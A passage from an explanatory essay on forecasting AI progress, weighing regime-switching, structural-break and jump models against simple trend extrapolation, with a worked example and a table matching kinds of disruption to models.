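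In the worked example, a series of 28 quarters has a 69% chance (0.9 × 0.99²⁷) of containing no disrupted quarter. In those cases, no method can estimate how disruptions end. A new disruption begins in 0.9% of quarters, so ten would take about 1,100 quarters, or nearly 280 years, on average. Even with ten completed disruptions, the estimated chance of leaving a disruption would have a standard error of about 30% of its value. By comparison, Hamilton's estimates imply that about nine recessions begin in 131 quarters.

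Measuring more often would not solve this problem. Monthly data would show more clearly when a disruption began and how deep it was, but the seven years would still contain the same number of disruptions.

### Matching the model to the event

No contest has tested these models on AI, so the choice has to depend mainly on the mechanism that the forecaster has in mind.

| Event | Suitable model | What the forecaster must supply |
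|---|---|---|
| A war destroys data centres | One-off jump in installed compute | Frequency and size of the loss |
| A new training method changes the pace | Permanent break, with more breaks possible | Frequency of breaks and range of new growth rates |
| A licence dispute stops chip deliveries until a settlement | Recurring regime | Chances of entering and leaving, and growth in each regime |

A jump is the best choice when the loss happens all at once and the factories that would replace the destroyed chips keep working. If the war also closes those factories, the event is both a jump and the start of a disrupted regime.

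A break is better when the cause has no natural end. Reasoning training is one such cause, and a lasting international limit on training runs would be another. But a forecaster who models one past break and no future ones assumes that the present pace is permanent. For forecasts of more than a year or two, the version by Pesaran and colleagues, which allows for future breaks, is the better default.

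A regime makes sense when something, such as a settlement, repairs or new investors, tends to bring the old growth rate back. A forecaster who is unsure whether a slowdown is permanent can split the disrupted regime into a temporary version and a permanent one.

### The case for simpler models

A sceptic could use this evidence to argue against using regimes to forecast AI at all. Linear models forecast output as well as switching models, even with decades of data and many recessions. When Krolzig generated the data from a switching model, the correct model still gained only about 2%. AI has far less data and no agreed example of a disruption, so the probabilities of entering and leaving a disruption would come almost entirely from the forecaster's judgement. On this view, it is more honest to extend the trend and base the error bars on how far past extrapolations missed.

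This argument is good for next quarter's central forecast. In the worked example, the regime correction in normal times is only 0.05 doublings, well within the noise, so a forecaster who wants a single number for early 2027 loses little accuracy by extending the trend.

This argument is weaker for a five-year range, because past errors show only how wrong a trend can be in the conditions that produced them. The AI series with the best data have not yet had a serious interruption, so error bars based on that record would leave out most of the risk. Widening them by hand would add probability equally above and below the trend, but a blockade or a crash in investment can only slow progress.

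Extrapolating the trend also involves judgement, because it sets the chance of entering a disruption to zero. The 1% figure is at least stated in the forecast, so others can dispute it and recalculate the result with their own number.
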